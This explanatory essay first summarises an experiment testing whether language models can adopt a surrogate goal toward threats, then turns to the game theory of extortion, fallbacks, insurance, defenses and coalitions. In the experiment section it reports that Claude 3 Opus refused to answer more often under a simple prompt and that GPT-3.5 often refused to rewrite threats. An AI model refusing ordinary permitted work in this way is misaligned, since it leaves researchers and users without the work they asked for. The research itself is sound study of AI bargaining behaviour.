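Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In one version the company threatens to spread damaging rumors, and in another it threatens to burn the money that spreading them would cost. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The model could only give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled its answer 20 times for each threat.

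In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers wrote the instructions to correct both tendencies, so the results don't show how the models would respond to threats by default.

The researchers compared four methods. In the first, they explained the surrogate goal in the prompt. In the second, they fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples. The third split the task into three prompts. The model first determined whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as the equivalent ordinary threat, and finally responded to the rewritten version alone, which contained no sign that the original threat was harmless. The fourth used the same three steps, but the researchers also trained the model to do the rewriting.

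To look for side effects, they used 1,216 other situations in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat.

| Method | How well responses to the two threats matched | Change in behavior without a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much the worst | Just over 5% with written reasoning, more than 10% without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three steps, with or without training for rewriting | Close behind | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |

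The three-step method seems the best choice overall, because it matched responses almost as well as fine-tuning and interfered less with the model's other behavior. It also had little or no effect on scores in standard tests of ability, while the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse, mostly because the model refused to answer more often. However, the method fails when the model refuses to rewrite a threat, and GPT-3.5 refused so often that the researchers got usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

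The models, which also included GPT-4, date from 2023 and early 2024. Newer ones would probably find the rewriting easier, but their ordinary responses to threats may also differ. The greater limitation is that no opponent took part, so the experiment shows that an agent can treat burned money like hostile advertising, but not that a threatener would believe this and switch threats. Real targets also have more than two options. Bob could answer hostile advertisements with favorable ones, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for burned money.

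### A better fallback

A cautious agent can win back some of its lost share by improving its disagreement point. Suppose the player with square-root utility is again dividing $100 with a risk-neutral opponent, but will get *F* dollars from elsewhere if the talks fail. Nash's rule now maximizes

(√*x* − √*F*) × (100 − *x*),

and the solution is

√*x* = [√*F* + √(*F* + 300)]/3.

| Fallback | Cautious player gets | Risk-neutral player would get |
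|---|---|---|
| $0 | $33 | $50 |
| $12.50 | $50 | $56 |
| $25 | $59 | $63 |
| $80 | $90 | $90 |

A fallback of just $12.50 gives the cautious player as much as a bold delegate would, without the extra risk of breakdown. It adds about $17 to the cautious player's share but only $6 to a risk-neutral player's, because the cautious player had been giving up so much to avoid ending with nothing.

The agent with exponential utility benefits much less. If it is negotiating over $1 million and has a fallback of $125,000, it gets about $125,900, only about $900 more than its fallback. The player with square-root utility would get $500,000.

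Insurance can reduce what a defender pays an extortionist by limiting its loss if the threat is carried out. The defender with square-root utility who would pay $67 to save its $100 would pay only $10 if insurance replaced $80 of the loss, not counting the premium. A policy that reimburses the ransom would have the opposite effect, because giving in would then cost the defender almost nothing.

Backups work in a similar way. Suppose a firm's only asset is $10,000 worth of files, and a criminal has encrypted them. Without a backup, the firm would pay up to almost their full value. With a backup that works 95 percent of the time, a risk-neutral firm would pay at most $500, and one with square-root utility at most $975. But neither backups nor insurance can replace people who have died.

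### Making attacks less harmful

If shelters and spare power stations halved the port defender's loss in a war, from 100 to 50, the highest risk of war it would accept would rise from 9 percent to about 17 percent (10/60). To match the attacker's limit of 33 percent, the defender would have to reduce its loss to 20.

The defender could instead make attacks more likely to fail. Suppose its defenses stop 80 percent of attacks, and a failed attack does no damage and leaves the port in its hands. Only one attack in five then leads to the loss of 100, so the defender can accept a 45 percent chance of an attack. That is more than the attacker will accept if it still loses 20 from any attack, successful or not. Stopping about 73 percent of attacks would be enough to make the two sides' limits on acceptable risk equal.

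Protection works even if the attacker knows the defender is timid, which makes it more dependable than feigned madness or an announced policy of refusal. But a defender with less to fear will hold out longer, so a crisis may become riskier than it would have been without protection. If the attacker misjudges the defenses, both sides may hold firm.

### Coalitions

Allies can increase the attacker's loss from war by promising to retaliate. If their promise raised that loss from 20 to 150, the attacker's limit would fall from 33 percent to about 6, below the defender's 9, and the attacker would become the cautious side. But the attacker has to believe that the allies would retaliate, and it could try to frighten the most cautious of them into staying out.

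The threat of retaliation may also do little to deter some attackers. Echevarria (2025) suggests that autocratic governments tolerate heavy losses but care more about the chance that an attack will fail. If so, allies would do better to help the defender stop attacks than to threaten retaliation.

A coalition may also be able to disarm a reckless minority. In Christiano's example, a minority with 1 percent of the world's resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. If a failed attempt to disarm it would trigger that destruction, a majority that values resources linearly should try only if its chance of success is above 51 percent, or above 71 percent if its utility is the square root of its resources.

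The gamble is much more favorable if the coalition acts before the minority can carry out its threat. Apart from any losses from the attempt itself, failure would then leave the coalition no worse off than if it had waited and given up half, so even a cautious coalition could accept a small chance of success. A cautious coalition therefore has more reason than a bold one to watch for dangerous weapons and stop others from building them.
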